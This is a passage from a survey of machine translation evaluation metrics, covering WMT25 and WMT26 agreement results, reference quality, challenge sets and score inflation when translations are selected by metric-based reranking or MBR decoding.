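| Pair | Human p-value | Metric A | Gap | Metric B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| X and Z | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Y and Z | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
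| SPA | | | 0.917 | | 0.733 |

Metric A wrongly scores Z slightly above Y, so its pairwise accuracy is two thirds, while metric B orders all three pairs correctly. But the annotators could hardly separate Y and Z. B's scores separate those two more clearly than the human ratings justify, and don't clearly separate X from Y, although the ratings do. SPA therefore gives A the higher score.

A metric that gave every pair a p-value of 0.5, and so never favoured either system, would still score 0.66 in this example. It would score 0.5 if the human ratings left no doubt about any pair. An SPA of 0.55 is therefore a very poor result.

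### References at WMT25

The WMT25 evaluation task covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references, and about 20 translation systems for each pair. The organisers picked source texts that an automatic estimator rated as hard to translate, many of them as long as a paragraph. The table shows the average agreement that Lavie and the other organisers report for some of the 48 metrics and judges over the 14 pairs with references.

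| Metric | Compares the translation with | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | source, reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, without reference | source | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 as judge | source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
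| MetricX-25, with reference | source, reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | source, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | (uses the source alone) | 0.509 | 0.193 |

TASER and GEMBA-v2 are LLM judges built on OpenAI models. YiSi-1 measures how close the words of the translation are in meaning to those of the reference. The two sentinels are deliberately deprived of essential information to show how well a metric can perform without it. Sentinel-cand scores the translation without the source or a reference, and sentinel-src scores the source alone.

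At system level, the best reference-free judge, GPT-4.1, and the best evaluator with a reference, TASER, were statistically indistinguishable. At segment level, YiSi-1 and chrF beat every reference-free entry, the best of which was GEMBA-v2. This surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had beaten such simple ones in recent years. Replacing SPA with pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same ranking, so SPA isn't the cause. The organisers suspect that the cause was the difficult texts, longer segments, fewer segments and wider range of languages, but they call for further analysis.

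Running the same metric with and without a reference is a fairer test of what the reference adds. References raised MetricX-25's agreement with human judges by 0.046 at system level and 0.015 at segment level, and TASER's by 0.013 and 0.050. But the system-level gains were much smaller than the gap between GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi, neither of which uses references.

CometKiwi's result is worrying for anyone who optimises against it. Its system-level agreement with human judges was only 0.017 higher than that of sentinel-src, which gives every translation of a text the same score and so cannot tell systems apart. It also did worse at both levels than sentinel-cand, which ignores the source. On English–Italian and English–Maasai, the two pairs without references, CometKiwi scored 0.517, compared with 0.764 for GEMBA-v2.

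The low segment-level figures for some LLM judges need careful interpretation. Sentinel-src scores every pair as a tie, so its 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotators scored as equal. A metric that ordered all pairs at random, without ties, would be right on half of the remaining pairs and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below 0.40 even though it ranked systems very well, probably because LLM judges often return round numbers, which produces many ties, and the calculation can add ties but can't break them.

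*PEAR* presents a reference-free metric that takes two translations of the same source and predicts which is better and by how much. On WMT24 data, it outperformed both much larger reference-free metrics and reference-based ones.

### LLM judges at WMT26

In 2026 WMT changed its segment-level measure to a version of Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. PDP is the Pearson correlation between differences in human score, $h_i - h_j$, and differences in metric score, $m_i - m_j$, calculated over every pair of translations $i$ and $j$ of the same segment. It uses the size of the differences as well as their direction, so a pair that annotators scored 60 points apart has far more influence than one they scored two points apart. The WMT26 version is "screen-based", presumably because it compares translations that an annotator saw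 on one screen.

*Hy-MT3*, a report by Tencent, reprints part of the results table from the WMT26 findings paper by Lavie and colleagues. The figures are averages over eight language pairs that WMT asked participants to prioritise, including Czech–German, English–Icelandic and English–Northern Sámi.

| Metric | Reference-free | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | yes | 0.736 | 0.924 |
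| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | yes | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10, an ensemble | no | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | no | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | no | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | no | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, with Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | yes | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Tencent's judge, TransRubric, scored 0.744 and 0.920 when running on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its average across the two measures is 0.002 higher than the plain Gemini judge's, a difference too small to mean much, particularly in a developer's report on its own product.

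The best LLM judges now lead at both levels without a reference. Their segment-level lead may be due to stronger models or to a measure that penalises ties less, and the table isn't enough to tell which. The LLM judge based on Llama 3.3, however, did worse than chrF on both measures. Among the older trained metrics, the reference-based COMET-22 was again well ahead of the reference-free CometKiwi. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for WMT25, because the languages, the translation systems and the human protocol all changed.

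The references were now edited or automatically selected machine translations. They therefore gave the reference-based metrics in this table less independent information than at WMT25, and the results provide little evidence of how much a good human reference would help a strong LLM judge.

### When the reference is poor

The WMT23 metrics task findings paper, subtitled "Metrics might be guilty but references are not innocent", reported that poor references mislead metrics. At WMT25, Lavie and the other organisers measured the size of this effect. Annotators ranked the reference alone in first place in five language pairs, but between ninth and thirteenth in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German.

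From the first group to the second, system-level agreement fell by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF. It fell by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source, and by 0.030 for GPT-4.1. The ten metrics and judges whose agreement rose most, by 0.112 to 0.201, were all reference-free.

Not all of this is due to the references. Five of those ten are language models with at most 8 billion parameters, which probably handle Russian, Chinese and German much better than Estonian or Icelandic, two of the target languages in the first group. Their improvement may have little to do with reference quality. This doesn't explain why chrF became worse, since it only counts characters. The second group can't simply have been harder to rank either, because GPT-4.1 did almost as well there.

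### The argument against leaving out the source

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) object to reference-based scoring on principle in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They distinguish fluency, which a reader can judge from the translation alone, from adequacy, which is whether the translation preserves the meaning of the source. A reference is one translator's version of that meaning, so comparing a translation with it measures agreement between two texts in the target language. If both contain the same error, an evaluator can find it only by checking the source.

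A reference can also be more specific than the source. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", "his" could refer to either man. A translator may write that it was Mohan's proposal, either because the target language forces a choice or because they prefer that reading. A metric that compares translations with this reference will give a lower score to one that keeps the ambiguity, even though it is more faithful to the source.

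Many metrics take both the source and the reference as input. Gain and colleagues tested how each affects the score, using 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions. They scored each translation three times: with its own source and reference, with an unrelated source, and with an unrelated reference. The score should fall sharply when the source is unrelated, because the translation is then wrong, whereas an unrelated reference doesn't change the translation's quality.

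| Metric | Own source and reference | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| xCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 |

Giving COMET the wrong source barely changed its scores. Replacing the reference worsened them ten times as much, and had the larger effect on 99.5% of the examples. The other two metrics used the source far more but still depended more on the reference, though for MetricX-24 this was true only of translation into English. For translation from English, the two replacements worsened its scores about equally on average.

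This shows which text the metrics rely on, but not that relying on it makes them inaccurate. Real test sets almost never contain a completely unrelated reference, and training on matching texts does not teach a metric which one to rely on when they conflict. The agreement figures also count against the strong form of the argument. At WMT25, chrF and YiSi-1, which do not use the source, still ranked systems more accurately than any trained reference-free metric, presumably because a good reference conveys most of the source's meaning. Gain and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study by Huang and colleagues in which references consistently improved LLM judges, while adding the source sometimes made them worse.

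They want reference-free scoring to become the main way of judging adequacy, with the reference as supporting evidence. But as they point out, a metric can receive the source without basing its score on it, and this applies to reference-free metrics too. CometKiwi receives the source, yet its scores agreed with annotators less than those of sentinel-cand, which doesn't receive it.

### References made by machine

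Hiring human translators for every language pair is too expensive, and the WMT26 translation task had ten pairs with no human reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built pseudo-references for these pairs and six others. Seven language models, run with different prompts, produced up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. The team scored the candidates with MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET, all run without references, and a program then selected one candidate per document.

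The first selection rule combined the rankings from MetricX and CometKiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selected documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian misclassified as Malay, and most of the rest were fluent Russian or Ukrainian. For English–Kazakh, 51 of the 198 selected translations were in Russian. A second rule, similar to MBR decoding, chose among the top three candidates by their similarity to one another. It still left 87 flagged documents, because candidates in the same wrong language resemble each other.

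The final rule scored candidates with MetricX alone, standardised the scores across each document's candidates, and subtracted three times the language identifier's confidence if a candidate was in the wrong language. This removed every flagged document. The team used xCOMET's error marks only to break near-ties, and replaced 29 weak selections with versions that GPT-5.5 had edited.

The team had chosen MetricX after checking all three metrics against WMT25 human ratings. On 1,409 translations that annotators had rated best for their paragraph, MetricX correlated with the ratings at 0.495, xCOMET at 0.166 and CometKiwi at 0.071. However, these figures compare good translations of different texts, while a selection program chooses between translations of the same text. When the team compared translations in pairs, all three metrics agreed with the human preference on only 56% to 58% of pairs.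 Single human annotators may not do much better. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professionals agreed with an expert standard on 54.7% of pairs on average, and TransRubric agreed on 59.9%, though on different data.

The pseudo-references worked surprisingly well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to score 30 systems on the 1,363 segments that also had an independent human translation. The rank correlation between chrF scores and human ratings was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human references. They didn't repeat the test with a neural metric, and the test didn't cover the ten language pairs without human references.

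The references varied widely in quality. Annotators rated those the program had selected from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro within two ESA points of the strongest competing systems. They rated those from open models specialised in translation 14 to 17 points lower. The documents in the second group were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored about the same on both groups. MetricX had evidently given higher scores to translations that people found clearly worse.

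Pseudo-references also reintroduce the problem that references are supposed to prevent. Deutsch and colleagues described the translation a metric scores highest as its hidden reference. With pseudo-references, that translation more or less becomes the actual reference, so a system whose output resembles the translations MetricX scores highest gains even if the final metric is chrF. Resembling a model that supplied pseudo-references can also raise a system's score. GPT-5.5 had supplied 23% of them and got the highest chrF score of any system against them, but came eighth in the human ratings.

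### Agreement depends on which systems entered

All these figures describe a metric's agreement with people on one particular set of systems. Shayegh and Kazemi show how much the mix matters. They split each system's MQM score into adequacy errors, $a$, and fluency errors, $f$, and define the balance of a set of systems as

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(f)}.$$

If all the systems write fluently but some misunderstand the source, $\beta$ is close to 1, and a metric that is good at spotting errors of meaning will do well. The same metric may do badly on a set of systems that differ mainly in fluency. The balance between differences in meaning and differences in fluency changes considerably between years and language pairs, and nobody knows what it would be for translation systems in general. Shayegh and Kazemi correct for this by giving some systems more weight than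 others, but they can reach only balances that lie between those of actual pairs of systems in the set, so the weighting can't make up for kinds of system that didn't enter.

The average can also hide a badly misjudged system. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and each system appears in 19 of them. If a metric matches the human ratings perfectly on the other 171 pairs but confidently gets all 19 of one system's comparisons wrong, its SPA is still 0.90. A team that optimises against the metric is interested in exactly the 19 pairs that include its own system.

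There is some evidence from WMT25 that optimised systems lower the agreement between metrics and human judges. Lavie and the other organisers recalculated SPA after removing systems that their developers might have tuned on metrics, which left mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Without possibly tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
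| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.526 | 0.551 |

Agreement with human judges improved for the metrics that developers are most likely to optimise against, but hardly changed for chrF and GPT-4.1. For MetricX-25, the advantage of having a reference fell from 0.046 to 0.002. This would make sense if the reference had mainly helped by limiting score inflation in tuned systems, although the gap between COMET-22 and CometKiwi grew slightly.

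Sentinel-cand improved the most, although no developer has a reason to optimise against it. It may share errors with COMET-22, since it learned from WMT ratings with the same kind of encoder, and a system tuned on one could score too high on the other. The improvement may also have come from using a smaller, different set of systems. The judge based on Command R7B, a small language model, lost 0.090 in the same comparison, so the change of systems must have had some effect. Removing the tuned systems still left CometKiwi close to the level of no information, so they can't account for most of its poor result.

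The WMT25 organisers calculated how far apart two systems must be on a metric for an 80% chance that their human ratings also differ significantly. For CometKiwi, the required gap was 0.048, about ten times the difference that is usually enough for statistical significance on the metric's own scores. A CometKiwi gain of 0.01 can therefore be statistically significant but too small to predict a difference in human ratings. The 0.048 figure is based on the systems that entered WMT25, so a developer who reaches it by reranking with CometKiwi can't assume the same 80% chance.

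## Tests on deliberately flawed translations

Agreement figures show how a metric scores translations from competing systems, and most of those translations are fairly good. The figures provide little evidence of how it scores faults that are rare in a competition but that a system optimised against the metric might produce often. Researchers use challenge sets to test for this. They write a translation with one known fault and check whether the metric scores it below a sound translation of the same text.

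The method comes from tests of translation systems. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote short English sentences that each posed one known difficulty for translation into French, so that people could judge the output with a yes-or-no question. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a challenge set for metrics that covers 68 phenomena. One is text that should stay untranslated, such as the title in a sentence about the song "The Toxic Waltz". The correct German version keeps the title in English, and the faulty version translates it. WMT now runs a competition for challenge sets, and it begins with a "Breaking Round" for the people who build them.

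### Copied source text

Some systems return the source text instead of translating it. Amrhein and colleagues expected reference-free metrics that compare embeddings, the vectors a network computes for a text, to fail to detect this error, because a copy has the same embedding as the source and would count as a perfect match.

At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues found that several systems, particularly Command R7B and EuroLLM-9B, had copied large parts of the source. They tested whether copying raises scores from CometKiwi-XL, the 3.5-billion-parameter version of CometKiwi used in their automatic ranking. They used it to score the human references, the untranslated source texts, and mixtures that began with source words and ended with reference words. They also scored the reference part of each mixture alone.

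| Share copied from the source | Mixture of source and reference | Same text with the copied part deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None (full reference) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| First 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| First 75% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All (full source) | 0.23 | – |

Copying the source text did not inflate the scores. A text that was half source and half reference scored 0.38, well below the full reference, and copied words scored no higher than omitted words.

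The metric's design is the likely reason. The prediction in *ACES* fits a metric that computes separate vectors for the source and the translation and measures how close they are. CometKiwi processes both texts together, and its last layer is trained on human ratings, so it doesn't necessarily give identical texts a high score.

These are averages for one metric, and Kocmi and colleagues saw individual cases in which some metrics appeared to reward copying. Across the real outputs, however, the amount of copying was only weakly related to the scores. The strongest positive correlation was 0.061, for xCOMET-XL, which uses a reference where one exists. The correlation for CometKiwi-XL was negative.

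### Text in the wrong language

A system can also produce a faithful translation in the wrong language. At WMT25, some systems asked to translate into Marathi wrote partly or mostly in Hindi.

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on this fault in *MSLC25*, a challenge set from the National Research Council Canada. They used 18 news segments available in English, Japanese and Chinese, and the task was to translate Japanese into Chinese. One faulty "translation" was the English text, which has the right meaning but contains no Chinese. One of the researchers wrote the other by hand, mixing English and Chinese while preserving the full meaning.

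| Metric | Uses a reference | Mixture scored higher | English scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | no | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | no | 1 | 17 |
| Polycand-2 | no | 17 | 1 |
| mr7.2.1 | no | 18 | 0 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 2 | 16 |
| BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1, COMET-22 | yes | 18 | 0 |

UvA-MT scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, and mr7.2.1 is an LLM judge. Polycand-2 belongs to the COMET family but also receives two other systems' translations of the same source. These extra translations probably served as substitute references and helped it detect the missing Chinese.

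Knowles and colleagues leave open how a metric should score mixed-language text, since that depends on the reader, but someone who reads only Chinese would understand some of the mixed text and none of the English. The test compares two faulty texts, so it doesn't show that any metric would score English above a correct Chinese translation.

CometKiwi's failure here is compatible with its good result on copying. Its input does not state the target language, and the English text is a good translation of the Japanese, whereas a copy of the source isn't a translation. The missing target language is probably also why Kanojia and colleagues got Russian texts when they selected Kazakh references by metric.

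With a reference, most metrics no longer scored the English text above the mixture, because only the mixture shares Chinese words with the reference. The exception was MetricX-25, which scored the English text higher in 16 of 18 cases, even though it had a Chinese reference and Google had added the names of both languages to its input. Supplying the target language therefore doesn't guarantee that it will affect the score.

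### Empty strings and nonsense

In another test, Knowles and colleagues paired 10 punctuation marks, 10 words, 10 phrases and 10 longer segments with empty translations, an extreme case of leaving text out. They also paired non-empty translations with an empty source and reference, an extreme case of inventing text. For context, they compared the results with the range of scores that each metric gave to real WMT25 submissions.

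None of the three new reference-free metrics in this test reliably gave low scores to both empty translations and text invented for an empty source. The LLM judge mr7.2.1 gave invented text its lowest score every time, but it put some empty translations of long segments in the top half of its range. UvA-MT gave all empty translations the same very low score, but it scored some long invented texts near the middle of the range for real submissions. Polycand-2 also scored some long invented texts too high, although it, too, could compare them with the empty source.

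Among the metrics that use references, MetricX-25 gave empty translations scores around the middle of its range. Google had trained its predecessor, MetricX-24, on empty strings labelled with the worst possible score, so a fix in one version of a metric may not carry over to the next. BLEU and chrF don't have this problem, because they give their lowest scores whenever nothing in the translation matches the reference.

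Knowles and colleagues produced nonsense translations by saving a Japanese–Chinese system at six stages of its training. The earliest version wrote repetitive, almost entirely unreadable text, and the last was of middling quality. CometKiwi, UvA-MT and MetricX-25 all had difficulty ranking the worst versions. UvA-MT scored the worst one about as high as the strong WMT25 systems, perhaps because repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict. The researchers warn that this difficulty with poor translations could affect systems trained on such metrics, especially early in training, when much of the output is still poor.

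The comparison with WMT25 systems is approximate, because the metrics scored whole documents from the six versions but shorter segments from those systems. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain why gibberish scored as well as good translations.

### Faults in the reference

A reference-based metric can also fail because the reference is faulty. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) planted seven types of error in references and measured how eight widely used metrics responded in three language pairs. The errors are realistic, since annotators at WMT24 had found mistakes in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

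The newer trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, were more robust than older ones. But trained metrics scored references in unrelated languages as nearly correct, a failure similar to CometKiwi's with English text. Multilingual encoders represent meaning in much the same way in every language, which makes these metrics possible but can also make their scores insensitive to which language a text is in.

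No metric detected wrong names in the reference. In a ranking of nine translation systems, these errors reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs. A reference therefore protects against some of the failures in the Canadian tests but introduces others, which do not affect reference-free metrics.

### Preferences between equally good translations

Besides giving bad translations good scores, a metric can favour one of two equally good translations while its average scores look normal. Knowles and colleagues found a minor case when they scored 20 pairs of English translations from Czech that differed only in British or American spelling. Polycand-2 scored the American version higher in 16 pairs. If it had no preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. CometKiwi split evenly, 9 to 9 with two ties. A reference-based metric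 would favour the spelling in the reference.

Gender is a more serious case. English "academic" can refer to a man or a woman, but Italian usually requires a masculine or feminine form. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 reference-free metrics on pairs of professional translations that differed only in grammatical gender. If the source doesn't reveal the person's gender, both versions should score the same. Most metrics scored the masculine version significantly higher in most of the eight target languages, and the gap grew with model size in the CometKiwi family. Most also scored gender-neutral wording below gendered wording.

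The team then used sentences in which a word such as "her" makes one version wrong. They counted an error whenever the wrong version scored at least as high as the right one.

| Metric | Errors | Error rate for women ÷ error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL (2023) | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET-XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 11% | 1.70 |
| MetricX-23-XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 16% | 1.15 |
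| Mistral 7B as judge | 74% | 1.13 |

A ratio near 1 is not always a good sign. Mistral 7B's ratio was close to 1 because the model usually failed to distinguish the masculine and feminine forms. When the clue to the person's gender was in the preceding sentence, it gave both versions the same score 85% of the time.

A metric's accuracy can also improve while its bias worsens. The 2022 CometKiwi's error rate fell from 28% when it received the preceding sentence in English only to 19% when it also received a translation of that sentence. The improvement came mainly from sentences about men, and the ratio rose from 0.84 to 6.68.

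Filtering data or reranking candidates with such a metric carries its bias towards masculine forms into the results. In an English–Italian example with CometKiwi-XXL, a typical filtering threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine versions but only 63% of the equally valid feminine ones. Zaranis and colleagues also reranked 50 candidates per sentence from TowerInstruct, a translation model, for sources that leave the gender open. Before reranking, matches with masculine forms exceeded matches with feminine forms by 45.7 on their measure. Reranking with the 2022 CometKiwi widened the gap to 46.8 but raised the system's COMET-22 score by about 0.9 points, so that score alone would not have revealed the wider gap.

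CometKiwi-XXL narrowed the gap to 43.5, although it had shown the stronger masculine preference on the ambiguous pairs. Both changes are small, but they show that a metric's bias on constructed pairs doesn't reliably predict the effect of reranking. There is now a challenge set for gender bias in reference-free metrics, GAMBIT+. *FairQE* (2026) cites it and proposes a system of several AI agents to reduce the bias.

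### Disagreement on ordinary translations

Known faults explain little of the disagreement between metrics on real output. Kocmi and colleagues compared the five metrics in their automatic ranking on about 370,000 translated paragraphs. For each source paragraph, they ranked the systems' translations by each metric and divided each ranking into tenths. A translation's spread is the distance between the highest and lowest tenths that any of the five metrics gave it, so the maximum is 9. The last column below shows the spreads calculated for five metrics that assign tenths independently at random.

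| Spread of at least | Share of translated paragraphs | Share if metrics were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 56% | 94% |
| 6 | 24% | 74% |
| 8 | 6% | 35% |

The metrics clearly have something in common, but on nearly a quarter of the paragraphs at least two of them differed by 0.6 or more. On about 22,000 paragraphs, one metric placed a translation at or near the top while another placed it at or near the bottom. At least one of the two must be badly wrong each time, but identifying which would require human ratings.

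The main disagreement is between LLM judges and trained metrics, not between metrics with and without a reference. Among paragraphs with a spread above 5, the Command A judge and xCOMET were at opposite extremes about 22,100 times. The Command A judge and CometKiwi, both reference-free, were at opposite extremes 16,200 times, compared with 11,000 for CometKiwi and xCOMET. The two LLM judges were at opposite extremes least often, 9,600 times. We would expect this pattern if metrics of the same family share errors, and it makes xCOMET a doubtful check on a system optimised with CometKiwi.

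Kocmi and colleagues checked whether source copying or wrong-language text explained these disagreements and found no consistent pattern. Most of the errors must therefore have other causes, for which nobody has yet built a test.

### Faults that nobody thought to construct

A challenge set contains only faults that somebody thought of, often after seeing them in real output. For example, Knowles and colleagues began to study empty strings because a system at WMT23 had happened to submit some. An optimiser, however, keeps any wording that scores well, including wordings with faults that nobody has identified.

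A good result on a challenge set can also overstate how reliable a metric will be under optimisation, because most tests compare two translations, while an optimiser chooses among many. If a metric scores a sound translation above a flawed one in 95% of pairs, and its mistakes are independent, a sound translation will outscore all of ten flawed ones only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time.

Researchers can instead find a metric's faults by optimising against it and examining the output. Zaranis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amrhein and Sennrich, who used MBR decoding to search for weaknesses in COMET and found that it often misses wrong numbers and names. Yan and colleagues similarly obtained absurd translations by maximising BLEURT.

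## Experiments that choose among candidate translations

The simplest way to measure score inflation is to keep the translation model fixed and change only the method for choosing among its outputs. Researchers generate several candidates for each source text, use a metric to choose one, and then score the chosen translations with other metrics or show them to human raters. Because the model's weights and training data stay the same, only the selection method can explain a difference in results. Competition entries are harder to compare because they differ in size, data and method at once.

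The baseline in most studies is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word piece. To get candidates that differ from one another, researchers usually draw word pieces at random according to the model's probabilities. A single random candidate is often worse than the greedy translation, so selection has to make up that difference before it can improve on the baseline.

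The available candidates also limit what selection can achieve. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) report in *Ladders in Chaos* that candidates generated in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones, are more varied than independently generated candidates and include better translations, particularly when the set of candidates is small.

### The two selection rules

Reranking by a reference-free metric $M$ keeps the candidate

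$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} M(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the source text and $C$ the set of candidates. MBR decoding replaces $M(x, y)$ with the candidate's average similarity to all the candidates, itself included. With 128 candidates, reranking runs the metric 128 times and MBR decoding 16,384 times.

The German sentence "Der Zug kommt um halb acht an" means "The train arrives at half past seven", although "acht" means "eight". The example scores below are invented.

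| Candidate | CometKiwi | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | MBR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train arrives at half past seven. | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.933 |
| B: The train gets in at 7:30. | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| C: The train arrives at half past eight. | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.907 |

Reranking keeps C, which is wrong by an hour, and the CometKiwi score rises from an average of 0.833 to 0.85. MBR decoding keeps A, but it ranks C above the correct candidate B because C differs from A by a single word and this metric hardly penalises the difference.

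Developers can also combine several metrics, either by taking a weighted sum of the scores or by ranking the candidates on each metric and keeping the one with the best average rank. *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan, 2025) describes a WMT25 entry of this general kind, which sampled 512 candidates per text from an ordinary language model and scored each with several reference-free metrics.

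### Selection by COMET and BLEURT

Pombal and colleagues tested MBR decoding with Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. They drew 20 candidates for each segment of the WMT23 test sets and selected one with each of four metrics. All four metrics need a reference, so the candidates served as makeshift references during selection, and they used the human reference only for evaluation. The table shows English–Chinese results for three of the four metrics.

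| Selection | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX, no reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.34 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.32 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.17 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.18 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. It also raised CometKiwi by 0.72, although CometKiwi had no part in the selection. A developer who checked the result only with CometKiwi would have seen the improvement confirmed and missed the sharp decline in chrF.

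English–Chinese is the most extreme of the four translation directions in the study. In the other three, selecting by COMET lowered chrF by 0.9 to 1.3 points and raised the scores on every neural metric, including BLEURT.

With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower scored only 0.10 points higher on COMET than the small one. Choosing among 20 outputs of the small model raised its score by 1.16 points, more than ten times as much as making the model ten times larger. Pombal and colleagues had no human ratings of these outputs, so nobody can say how much of that gain was inflation, but it would be surprising if all of it were real.

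Repeating the experiment with 50 candidates increased the COMET gain to 1.50 points but reduced the chrF loss to 2.88. If the loss came only from optimising too hard against COMET, it should have grown as well. Part of the loss probably arises because random candidates are at a disadvantage against greedy translations, and a larger pool reduces that disadvantage.

### The segments behind the disagreement

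Pombal and colleagues then looked at how COMET and chrF changed on individual English–Chinese segments. As a control, they compared the greedy translations of the large and small Tower models, which no metric had influenced. The two metrics moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they compared COMET-selected translations with greedy ones, the metrics agreed in direction on only about 63% of segments, and on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell.

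The difference in the averages therefore comes from a minority of segments, and on most segments selection by COMET shows no sign of a problem. But the distortion also affects segments where chrF doesn't fall. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. Pombal and colleagues note that, without interference, a gain of that size would correspond to people preferring the system about 95% of the time.

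The same pattern appeared when they replaced chrF with human scores from WMT24. They compared two systems, Tower-v2-70B with MBR decoding by COMET and GPT-4 as a system free of interference, with four systems that had not used COMET. The differences in COMET score were again more favourable to Tower than the human differences. This comparison is less controlled than the others because Tower and GPT-4 are different models, rather than one model with two selection rules.

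Score inflation also affects LLM judges. Selecting Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade text, raised its own average grade from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with a second judge, InstructScore, had a similar effect, and selecting with either judge slightly raised the other's score. Both are far weaker than the judges that led at WMT26, so the size of the effect may be different for those judges.

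### Worse translations or different wording

When selection by a neural metric lowers chrF or BLEU, the chosen translations may be worse, or they may be just as good but worded less like the reference. We can't tell which from the size of the drop. In the train example, suppose the reference is "The train arrives at half past seven". Six of the seven words in the wrong candidate C match it, but only three of the six words in the correct candidate B do. Replacing A with B, a harmless paraphrase, therefore lowers the scores far more than replacing it with C, which gives the wrong time.

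Human ratings can distinguish the two explanations, and an early set favoured the harmless one. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues had professional translators rate translations that MBR decoding had selected using several metrics. The baseline was beam search, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. The translations selected using BLEURT had better MQM scores than those from beam search, and the difference was significant for English–German. They also scored better than translations selected using chrF or a sentence-level BLEU, so similarity of wording was a poorer guide to quality than BLEURT.

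Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, found cases of both kinds. They compared four ways of choosing among candidates. The first reranked up to 200 candidates by COMET-QE, an early reference-free metric. The second used MBR decoding with COMET on 50 candidates. The third, tuned reranking, used a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the model's log-probability, with weights set to maximise COMET on separate data. The fourth used tuned reranking to shorten the list and MBR decoding to choose from it. The table shows each method's changes from beam search. Higher is better on the MQM score used here.

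| Selection | BLEU, En–De | COMET, En–De | MQM, En–De | BLEU, En–Ru | COMET, En–Ru | MQM, En–Ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE alone | −6.2 | +0.02 | −2.2 | −3.5 | +0.08 | −3.5 |
| MBR with COMET | −3.0 | +0.06 | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.09 | +3.9 |
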